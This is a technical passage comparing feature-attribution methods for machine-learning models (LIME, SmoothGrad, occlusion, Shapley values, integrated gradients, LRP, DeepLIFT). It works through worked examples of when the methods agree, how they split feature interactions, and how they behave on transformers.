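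The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME can fail when a function has jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. These conditions are too weak to exclude jumps. A step from 0 to 1 has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME fitted at the jump gives 0.40/σ, which tends to infinity as σ shrinks. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of such steps, so the equivalence fails for them.

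### Masks lead to occlusion

Ordinary LIME also gives more weight to altered inputs near the original, but narrowing its kernel moves its scores toward occlusion rather than toward the gradient.

Suppose the surrogate is linear, with an intercept and one score φᵢ for each of the n features, and is fit without a penalty. A mask that removes k features has weight wₖ, where w₀ = 1 and the weights fall as k grows. With n + 1 coefficients, a surrogate can exactly match the outputs for the full input and the n single removals, and its scores then equal the occlusion scores. It makes errors only on masks that remove two or more features, so its total weighted squared error is at most w₂K for some constant K. The best surrogate's total can't be larger, so its error is at most √(K·w₂/w₁) on any single-removal mask and √(K·w₂) on the full input. As the kernel narrows, w₂ becomes negligible compared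 with w₁, both errors vanish, and the best surrogate's scores approach the occlusion scores.

LIME's score has an exact formula for every kernel width if each removal multiplies the weight by the same factor a. Tan and colleagues show that this weighting is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + a). The features are then uncorrelated, so the score φᵢ is the mean output with feature i kept minus the mean output with it removed. This is the feature's average marginal contribution when each of the other features is present with probability p. It equals the Banzhaf value at p = 1/2 and approaches occlusion as p approaches 1.

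In the running example, both scores equal 2p = 2/(1 + a). They are 1.82 for a = 0.1 and 1.98 for a = 0.01, and they approach occlusion's scores of (2, 2) as a approaches 0.

Narrowing the kernel cannot produce the gradient, (4, 1), because it changes the weights of the altered inputs without moving them. However small a is, the nearest altered inputs are still (0, 2) and (1, 0). To approach the gradient with masks, the analyst would have to move the baseline towards the input. With the baseline (1 − h, 2 − h), occlusion gives (4h − 2h², h). Dividing by h gives (4 − 2h, 1), which tends to (4, 1) as h tends to 0.

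The limit also depends on whether the surrogate has an intercept. Without one, if the empty mask gives an output of zero, the surrogate must satisfy completeness in the limit, and it does so by shifting every occlusion score by the same amount. In the running example, the occlusion scores sum to 2 more than the prediction, so each falls by 1 and the limit is (1, 1).

Changing the kernel width can even reverse a score's sign. In Lundberg and Lee's example of the sick patient, each symptom raises the sickness score by 5 on its own and lowers it by 3 when the other symptom is present. LIME's score for each symptom is therefore 5(1 − p) − 3p = 5 − 8p, where p is the weight given to the case in which the other symptom is present. This score is 1 with equal weights and −3 in the occlusion limit. At p = 5/8 it is 0, so a user who happened to choose that value would conclude that neither symptom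 matters.

How close LIME comes to occlusion in practice depends on its default weights, which sources describe differently. Tan and colleagues write the weight for images as exp(−k/σ²) with σ = 0.25, which makes *a* about 10⁻⁷. But according to *What does LIME really see in images?*, by Garreau and Mardaoui, the default code uses the cosine distance between masks, so a mask that removes half the patches still has a weight of 0.5. If that is right, the vanishing weights that Tan and colleagues blame for LIME's instability come from their version of the formula, and image LIME with default settings is much closer to the Banzhaf value than to occlusion.

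Their remedy, drawing each mask with probability proportional to its weight, also has a problem at this setting. They report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. Taken literally, their formula removes any given patch about once in nine million draws, so 400 masks of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all leave the image untouched. The fit would then give every patch the same score, which is stable but useless. Their theoretical case for the remedy compares two upper bounds on the number of samples needed, but a looser bound for ordinary LIME doesn't prove that it needs more.

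### LIME as the software runs it

LIME's software for tables divides each feature's range into bins, usually quartiles, a step that the mask analysis leaves out. For each feature, the surrogate's only input is whether the altered value falls in the same bin as the original. A typical explanation is therefore about "income between 30,000 and 45,000" rather than income in general.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the scores for a simplified version of this procedure, and then, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), for the default code. Garreau and Mardaoui did the same for images. All three analyses assume a large number of samples and no penalty on the coefficients, but they differ in other ways:

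| Version of LIME | Model | Altered inputs | Weights depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tabular | Linear | Normal, centred on the data's mean | Euclidean distance from the input |
| Default tabular | Any bounded model, continuous features | Random bin for each feature, then a normal draw cut off at the bin's edges | Number of features in a different bin |
| Images | Any bounded model | Each patch kept with probability 1/2 | Cosine distance between masks |

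For a linear model, the simplified version scores each feature as its slope times a factor that differs between features and depends on the kernel width. With the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a width of 1, the scores are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, only the second score disappears.

The factor is the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin minus its weighted average outside. Changing the width moves the centre of the weighted sample. When that centre is at the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the feature gets zero attribution, however steep the model is.

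Under the default weights, the scores for a linear model don't depend on the kernel width, but the number of bins can bring them to zero in the same way. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its value in the input being explained is 1, and the model's slope for it is 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the score is the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the others also average 0, so the score is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg brought all ten scores of a ten-feature linear model close to zero by going from four bins to five.

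Binning also makes the scores change in steps. With four bins, every value between 0 and 5 gets the same score, 3.33, and the score jumps to 10 just above 5. Two applicants with almost the same income can therefore get very different explanations, even if the model is smooth.

For nonlinear models, the default procedure compares the average output when a feature stays in its bin with the average when it moves to another. The other features may move too. With ten features and four bins, each of them stays in its own bin only about a quarter of the time. At the default kernel width, an input whose features have all changed bins still has a weight of 0.51, so the fit is hardly local.

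Garreau and von Luxburg showed that this produces false signals. They trained a tree on a function that is flat except for one bump, then explained an input far from the bump but in the same bin as the bump along the first feature. That feature got a high score even though the model was flat around the input, because altered inputs that stayed in that bin but changed the second feature could land on the bump.

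Garreau and von Luxburg also write that all the scores vanish as the kernel narrows, which contradicts their result that kernel width has no effect for linear models. Without a penalty, the score for feature j converges to a form of occlusion: the average output in the input's own bins minus the average when only feature j moves to another bin. The scores in their plots fall to zero, but they ran those experiments with LIME's default ridge penalty, which dominates the fit when the sample weights become small.

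Sign changes like those in the symptom example also occur in trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg found one in a kernel regression on wine data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slightly changing the kernel width reversed the sign of 20 per cent of LIME's coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit records. Some of these coefficients may have been so close to zero that sampling error could have reversed them anyway. The paper announces work on a closed form for continuous piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks.

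Sampling error affects rankings most when features are about equally important. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs. The rankings became less stable as the true coefficients moved closer together, and rankings of ten features were generally less stable than rankings of five.

For images there are no bins. When the model is linear, a patch's score is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's slope for that pixel times the pixel's difference from its replacement, whatever the kernel width. By default, the replacement is the patch's average colour. Integrated gradients with the same baseline gives the same total for a linear model, and Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far this match extends to trained networks. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the five highest-scoring patches under each method by dividing the number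 of shared patches by the number of distinct patches across the two lists.

| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Deepest of three convolutional networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

Random choice would give an overlap of about 0.05 on the larger images. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share two or three patches out of five, which is well above chance but too low to justify using one method in place of the other. The near-perfect match came from a network that classified only 35 per cent of images correctly. The link does not hold for random forests, because integrated gradients is zero for them and LIME generally is not.

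*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a closed-form expression for LIME's scores on text, where LIME perturbs the input by removing words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies it to a simple attention-based classifier. LIME's scores for this classifier are roughly a linear function of the attention weights and differ considerably from the gradient. A word's LIME score is close to zero when the product of attention weight and value in the network is about the same for the word as for the placeholder that replaces it. The gradient can still be large, because it measures the effect of a small change to the word's numerical representation, while LIME measures the effect of swapping the word for the placeholder.

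## Models and baselines for which the methods give the same scores

The removal framework and the curve-fitting framework leave out epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT, because these methods depend on a network's layers as well as its outputs. Ancona and colleagues connect them to the gradient methods by proving that each is gradient times input with the derivative at every nonlinearity replaced by a different slope. This shared form makes it fairly easy to work out for which networks the methods must agree.

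### A modified chain rule

Take a unit j that receives activations xᵢ from the layer below, computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and outputs h(zⱼ), where h is its activation function. Epsilon-LRP starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards. If unit j has received a score rⱼ, it passes to input i the share

rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)

where the small constant ε takes the sign of zⱼ. An input that feeds several units adds up its shares. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule starts with f(x) − f(x′) and does the same with differences:

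rⱼ · wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)

The primes mark values from running the network on the baseline.

To get from epsilon-LRP's rule to a chain rule, ignore ε and write a unit's score as its output times a multiplier, rⱼ = h(zⱼ) · mⱼ. At the output unit the multiplier is 1. The share of input i is then

xᵢ · wⱼᵢ · [h(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · mⱼ

This is again an activation times a multiplier, so the same step works for the next layer down. The multipliers follow the ordinary chain rule, except that h(z)/z replaces the derivative h′(z). The same argument works for DeepLIFT.

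| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | h′(z) | x |
| Epsilon-LRP | h(z)/z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′) | x − x′ |

A programmer can therefore compute either method's scores in standard software with a few lines of code that override the derivative of the activation function.

### Agreement among the backward methods

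For a ReLU, h(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, just like the derivative. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. This equality holds only if ε is negligible, because ε multiplies each unit's score by z/(z + ε), which is one half when ε equals z. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Explainability* that a large ε also makes heat maps sparser and less noisy, because only the strongest contributions remain.

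The two methods still give the same scores when the network has biases, provided that zⱼ in the denominator includes them, as in Ancona and colleagues' definition. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), both methods give (2, 1). These scores sum to 3, but the output is 2 because the bias contributes −1. FullGrad also scores the biases, so its scores sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey's formula for FullGrad adds the whole bias contribution to every feature's score, which would count it once per feature instead of once in total.

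If a network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero, a baseline of zero makes every unit's z′ and h(z′) zero. DeepLIFT's slope then reduces to h(z)/z, the ratio epsilon-LRP uses, so the two methods give the same scores. This holds for both ReLU and tanh, but with tanh neither method equals gradient times input. For tanh(x) at x = 3, both give 0.995, the full output, while gradient times input gives 0.03 because the curve is almost flat there.

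Integrated gradients gives the same scores as the other three methods on ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is zero. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive α scales every pre-activation z by α and changes no signs, so the same units stay active and f(αx) = α · f(x). The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, so its average equals its value at x, and integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

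Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. If f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x) for some k of at least 1, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by k. The running example x₁²·x₂ has k = 3, which is why its scores were (4, 2) under gradient times input and (4/3, 2/3) under integrated gradients. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to use the scores during training, since integrated gradients requires many gradient evaluations per input. Removing the biases from a network cuts this to one evaluation, and they found that it reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The equality holds for a raw class score but not for the probability that a softmax computes from it.

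DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also agree on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, whatever the biases, activation function or baseline. Each hidden unit's z changes at a constant rate along the straight line from baseline to input, so the average of h′(z) over the line equals (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′), which is DeepLIFT's slope. With more layers, z can change at a varying rate or reverse direction along the line, so this argument no longer applies.

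### Additive and multilinear models

The other equalities depend on the function alone, so they hold for any kind of model. An additive model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), so changing a feature affects only its own term. Occlusion therefore gives feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). The Shapley value is the same because the feature contributes this amount whatever order the features are added in. Integrated gradients also gives this score, because it integrates the derivative of fᵢ from x′ᵢ to xᵢ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proves that a method must give these scores if it satisfies completeness, gives unused features zero and scores a sum of models by adding their scores.

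*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) states that the two methods give equal scores for additive models whose terms are differentiable almost everywhere, but this condition is too weak. A function that steps from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input meets it, yet integrated gradients gives a score of 0 and the Shapley value gives 1. The terms must also have no jumps. Gradient times input can still differ from both methods. For the term x₁² with a zero baseline, it gives 2x₁², while they give x₁².

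For multilinear models, such as x₁·x₂, integrated gradients still equals the Shapley value computed from the same baseline. For a product of k features with a baseline of zero, each feature's Shapley value is 1/k of the product, as in the earlier three-feature example. Integrated gradients gives the same share, because a feature's value times its derivative at the point αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the full product, and αᵏ⁻¹ averages to 1/k as α goes from 0 to 1. The equal split depends on every exponent being 1. For any other baseline, each feature can be written as its baseline value plus a change. Multiplying out then gives a sum of products of changes, and both methods score a sum term by term.

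The two methods also agree on the sum of a multilinear and an additive function. Sun and Sundararajan prove the converse, that a smooth function has this form if the methods agree on it for every baseline and input. The methods can still agree on other functions at particular points. For example, both give (1/2, 1/2) for x₁²·x₂² at (1, 1) because of symmetry.

A method based on derivatives can match one that uses only masked inputs when the function is multilinear. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that Shapley values use the function only at the corners of the box between baseline and input. The values at those corners determine a multilinear function everywhere in the box, so its derivatives contain no further information.

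Occlusion gives the whole product to every feature, so it differs from the Shapley value here. It equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, because the model is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. Sun and Sundararajan's example is a firm whose spending on an imported good is amount × price × exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both attribute 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the rate. Occlusion and the gradient times the distance both give 18, 82.5 and 30. These add up to 130.5, so departmental bonuses based on them would reward or blame people for 44.5 units of increase that did not occur.

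For a linear model, every method in the table below gives the weight times the distance from the baseline.

| Methods that agree | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP, gradient times input | ReLU network, biases counted, negligible ε | Zero |
| Epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT | Network without biases, activations zero at zero, negligible ε | Zero |
| Both of these pairs and integrated gradients | ReLU network without biases, negligible ε | Zero |
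| DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | One hidden layer, linear output | Any |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value, occlusion | Additive, no jumps | Any |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value | Multilinear plus additive, no jumps | Any |
| Occlusion, gradient times distance | Multilinear | Any |
| All six methods | Linear | Zero, or any for methods that take one |

### Four small models

For each of these models, some of the equalities don't hold. All scores use a baseline of zero, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

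| Model and input | Gradient times input | Epsilon-LRP | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 2/3) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) |
| σ(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1.99) | (0.50, −0.50) | (100.5, −100.0) | (0.50, −0.50) | (0.50, −0.50) | (0.38, −0.38) | (0.38, −0.38) |
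| ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (4, 4) | (8/3, 4/3) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no bias, so the four backward methods agree. The Shapley value and occlusion do not match them, because they also run the model on (0, 1), where the unit is off and x₂ has no output to reduce. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) never enters that region. The algebra guarantees that the four methods match on a network like this, so four matching heat maps are not independent confirmations.

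All four backward methods can also miss that one input has cancelled another. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) that estimates heart attack risk, where x₁ is chest pain and x₂ means that the pain worsens with breathing. The unit is off at (1, 1) and along the whole line from zero to that point, so the backward methods all give (0, 0). Occlusion gives (0, −0.9) and the Shapley value gives (0.45, −0.45), which at least show that the second symptom cancelled the first. In the networks that Dejl and colleagues examined, 49 per cent of neurons on average had conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods neglect.

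The bias in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) makes gradient times input and integrated gradients give different scores, because the unit is off for the first third of the line from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients, as it always does for a single unit. Nielsen and colleagues write that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule "is equivalent to" gradient times input and give no conditions. The equivalence fails for this model and for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient times input gives 0 and DeepLIFT gives 1.

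The sigmoid model outputs only 0.5025, yet epsilon-LRP gives scores of about 100 and −100. A sigmoid is 1/2 at zero, so h(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP produced no meaningful heat maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and they suspected that this growth was the cause.

In the last model, DeepLIFT's scores sum to 8 although the output is 4. Ancona and colleagues use the same function to show that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies features. Their version of DeepLIFT leaves the derivative of the product unchanged, so each factor gets credit for the whole product, the same double counting as in occlusion. The table treats epsilon-LRP the same way.

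### Testing sums of scores

To compare the methods on trained networks, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output from removing the whole set. This property is completeness when n is the total number of features and the definition of occlusion when n is 1.

They state that the five methods they study (the six above without the Shapley value) satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear. The "only if" is too strong, because the property tests for interactions between features, and a nonlinear model can have none. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, but additive models have no such pair. For example, all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every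 n on ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

Since no method can pass in general, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input and n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, set the features in each set to zero, and computed the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of those features' scores. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with n up to about 80 per cent of the features. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), ImageNet pictures and film reviews.

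Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had very similar correlations on most tasks, so DeepLIFT seems to be a good approximation of integrated gradients that takes much less computation. The exception was an LSTM trained on the film reviews, where the two methods diverged. This is expected from the product example, because an LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together. A much simpler network for the same reviews had the same accuracy, 87.3 per cent, and all the methods agreed on it, with correlations near 1 for almost every n. This network evidently added up the contributions of the words, with little effect from context.

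Occlusion did best for small sets, as its definition guarantees, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and the backward methods were usually better for larger sets. One handwritten zero illustrates why. Integrated gradients, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit. These images code the background as −1, so removing an empty pixel turned it grey. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Removing a single empty pixel probably mattered little while its neighbours still provided the same information.

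Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all three times too large would do just as well in this test. The results are therefore good evidence that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rank sets of features similarly on networks without products, but weaker evidence that the scores themselves match. Dejl and colleagues measured infidelity, which compares the scores with the effect of perturbing the input and does depend on scale. On one set of criminal justice records (COMPAS), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both had an infidelity of 12.01 for small perturbations. Gradient times input and LRP had identical values on six of seven datasets, as expected for ReLU networks.

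### Two networks for one function

Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because scores should not depend on such an arbitrary difference. This is persuasive if the user wants to know how the inputs affect the output, but an engineer debugging particular layers may want scores that reflect those layers.

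DeepLIFT gives their two networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), different scores at (3, 1) because of the outer unit. In the first network, the outer unit's z rises steadily from −1 to 1 along the line while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of the change in output to the change in z is 1/2, which matches the fraction of the line on which the unit is active. In the second network, the outer unit's z starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1. This unit is also active for half the line, but DeepLIFT gets a ratio of 1 because it compares only the endpoints.

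Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which they say does not hold for ratios of finite differences. But the formula they print as an inequality is an identity, because the intermediate differences cancel, so the ratios multiply correctly along a chain of units with one input each. The failure arises when a unit has several inputs, because the product of average slopes along a route through the network can then differ from the average of the slopes' product.

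"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different scores to its two equivalent networks. This is true if the LRP rule leaves biases out of the denominator, in which case LRP's scores match DeepLIFT's. With biases included, epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so it gives (3, −1) for both. With other activations, epsilon-LRP can still give equivalent networks different scores. For example, tanh(x) equals 2σ(2x) − 1, but at x = 1 epsilon-LRP gives 0.76 if the network has a tanh unit and 1.76 if it has a sigmoid unit, because the constant −1 in the sigmoid version receives its own score. Gradients and integrated gradients are the same for both versions.

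Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but the pair of ReLU networks is a counterexample. They also report that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide for small steps from the baseline. That is true for smooth networks but not very informative, because both methods then approach the gradient times the step.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, break most of the conditions in the table of equalities. Their attention layers multiply value vectors by attention weights that also depend on the input. Their normalisation layers divide by a quantity computed from the input, and many transformers use smooth activations such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is zero at zero, but its ratio h(z)/z can differ from its derivative, even in sign. At z = −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08.

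Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that recent versions of LRP for transformers are still gradient times input with altered derivatives in the chain rule. In practice, the programmer implements this by treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to study the errors of language models, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models.

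Normalisation shows why the derivatives need altering. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by its root mean square. For the vector (3, 4), the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Plain gradient times input gives the two entries 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to zero. The sum is zero for every vector, because multiplying the vector by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. In Hesse and colleagues' terms, k is 0, so dividing by k is impossible. LRP treats the root mean square as a constant, which makes the layer linear and gives the entries 0.85 and 0.

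Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so a method must also choose how to divide the credit for a product. Plain gradient times input credits each factor with the whole product. The older LRP rule treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all the credit to the value vector. AttnLRP, a newer variant, gives half to each factor, as do integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a zero baseline.

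Arras and colleagues compared these methods on more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They explained each model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one and counted how often the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) included part of the subject.

| Model | Gradient times input | LRP | AttnLRP | Random scores |
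|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |

On GPT-2, plain gradient times input does no better than chance, so its equality with LRP on ReLU networks doesn't show how the two methods compare on transformers. The test works only if the models rely on the subject, which is a reasonable assumption because Arras and colleagues scored only correct predictions and the distracting noun always called for the other verb form. The two LRP variants also differ from each other, and neither is better on every model, which Arras and colleagues could not explain. The models are small by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

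*LIG* (2026) avoids special rules by applying integrated gradients to each attention or feed-forward module separately. Completeness then holds for every module, so each module's scores add up to its whole change in output. But combining the scores across modules multiplies averages together, much as DeepLIFT does, and the result may not equal integrated gradients applied to the whole model at once.

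## How each method divides up interactions between features

If a model has no interactions and no jumps, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give the same scores from the same baseline. So when they disagree on a smooth model, they must be treating interactions differently. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They break a model's output into pieces that each belong to a set of features, then work out what share of each piece a method gives to each feature. Their framework covers gradient, removal and layer-by-layer methods, but not LIME or SmoothGrad.

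### Dividends and Taylor terms

A set's **Harsanyi dividend**, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in the set are present. For one feature it is the add-one score, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, we subtract what each feature produces alone:

H({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

Larger sets continue the pattern of alternating signs:

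H(S) = Σ over sets T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

v(T) equals v(∅) plus the dividends of all nonempty subsets of T. In Lundberg and Lee's example of the sick patient, fever and cough each have a dividend of 5, and the pair has a dividend of 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. In the running example, x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, the pair has a dividend of 2 and all other dividends are zero.

Taylor terms split the output more finely. Let dᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ be feature i's distance from the baseline. The Taylor series of a smooth function around the baseline is f(x′) plus a sum of terms of the form

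c · d₁^k₁ · d₂^k₂ · … · dₙ^kₙ

where c is the corresponding partial derivative at the baseline, divided by k₁! · k₂! · … · kₙ!. The exponent kᵢ is the feature's degree in the term, and a term involves the features whose degree is at least 1. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₁²·x₂ has two terms around zero, and both involve both features. At (1, 2) each term is 2, and the pair's dividend is 4.

Deng and colleagues prove that the terms that involve exactly the features in S always add up to H(S). When the analyst keeps only the features in T, the others are at distance zero from the baseline, so every term that involves one of them vanishes. The remaining terms and f(x′) add up to v(T). If we group these terms by the exact set of features they involve, the subtotals satisfy the same equations as the dividends. Those equations have only one solution, because the masks that keep one feature determine the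 subtotals for single features, the masks that keep two then determine those for pairs, and so on.

Whether something counts as an interaction depends on the baseline. Measured from (1, 1), with dᵢ = xᵢ − 1, the product x₁·x₂ equals 1 + d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂, so each feature also has its own effect. The proof also assumes that removing a feature resets it to the baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues show that even a linear model can have interactions under conditional removal. In the earlier example, where f = x₁ and the features are correlated, the pair has a dividend of −r·x₂.

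### The share each method gives

Deng and colleagues' main claim is that the scores from all fourteen methods are weighted sums of independent effects (the dividends of single features) and interaction effects (the dividends of larger sets). This claim is informative only if a fixed rule sets the weights, because with arbitrary weights almost any number is a weighted sum of almost any others.

Occlusion, the Shapley value and integrated gradients each have a rule for dividing up interactions. All three score a sum of functions by adding the scores of its parts, so we only need to look at how they score a single term t. Suppose t involves s features, and their degrees in t add up to K.

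Occlusion gives each of the s features all of t, because removing any one of them makes the whole term vanish. The Shapley value gives each feature t/s, because t appears only when the last of the s features is added, and each feature is last in 1/s of the orders. For integrated gradients, every distance at a fraction α of the way from baseline to input is α times its final value, so the derivative with respect to feature i, multiplied by dᵢ, is kᵢ · α^(K−1) · t. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives feature i (kᵢ/K) · t.

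The gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline uses only the endpoint, α = 1, so its share is kᵢ.

The same reasoning applies to LIME, which is not among the fourteen methods. When its weighting amounts to keeping each feature with probability p, a term involving feature i and s − 1 other features affects i's score only if those other features are all present, which happens with probability p^(s−1).

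| Method | Feature i's share of a term | Scores for x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Shapley value | 1/s | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | kᵢ/K | (4/3, 2/3) |
| LIME, features kept with probability p | p^(s−1) | (2p, 2p) |
| Gradient times distance | kᵢ | (4, 2) |

The average of p^(s−1) over all p from 0 to 1 is 1/s, so the Shapley value is the average of LIME's scores over the same range. This range includes values of p below 1/2, which give more weight to masks far from the input. Applying the table's shares to the sick patient's dividends gives the same scores found earlier.

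Integrated gradients scores depend on the individual Taylor terms, not just on their sum, the dividend. For example, the two terms of x₁²·x₂ − x₁·x₂ at (1, 2) are 2 and −2, so the pair's dividend is 0, and every method that uses only masked inputs returns (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ two-thirds of the first term and half of the second, and x₂ the rest, so the scores are (1/3, −1/3). No weight on a dividend of zero can produce these scores. Deng and colleagues write their formula for both dividends and Taylor terms, but only the Taylor version always works for integrated gradients.

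### Equal shares or shares by degree

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat each dividend as a function of the input and call it a synergy function. The synergy function of a feature set S varies with every feature in S and no others, and it is zero whenever one of those features is at its baseline. For a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁·x₂², with a baseline of zero, the four synergy functions are the four summands. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that any function splits into synergy functions in exactly one way, and the split requires no derivatives.

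An attribution method is then a rule for distributing synergies. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides each synergy equally among its features. Integrated gradients is the only linear method that divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents and also meets a continuity condition. The condition is that the scores for a function's Taylor approximations approach the scores for the function.

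Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer to divide interactions by degree, as integrated gradients does. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total. The Shapley value gives each feature half, which they call "unsophisticated".

An input's degree depends on how someone chose to code the inputs. Suppose the running example is the volume of a box with a square base, where x₁ is the side of the base and x₂ is the height. With side 1 and height 2, integrated gradients gives the side 4/3 and the height 2/3. If the model instead takes the area of the base, the volume is area times height, and the scores become 1 and 1, even though the box and the prediction are the same. The Shapley value is (1, 1) either way. Degrees matter if the user cares how the output grew as the inputs moved along the line, but they are hard to defend as a measure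 of how much the base contributed to the volume.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better, because integrated gradients usually gives brighter pixels more of an interaction. That doesn't follow from their formula, where a pixel's share depends on its degree and not on its value. For x₁·x₂, the split is equal however bright either pixel is. Brightness can matter indirectly when a model mixes terms. For x₁²·x₂ + x₁·x₂² at (10, 1), the terms are 100 and 10. Since x₁ gets the greater share of the larger term, the scores are 70 and 40.

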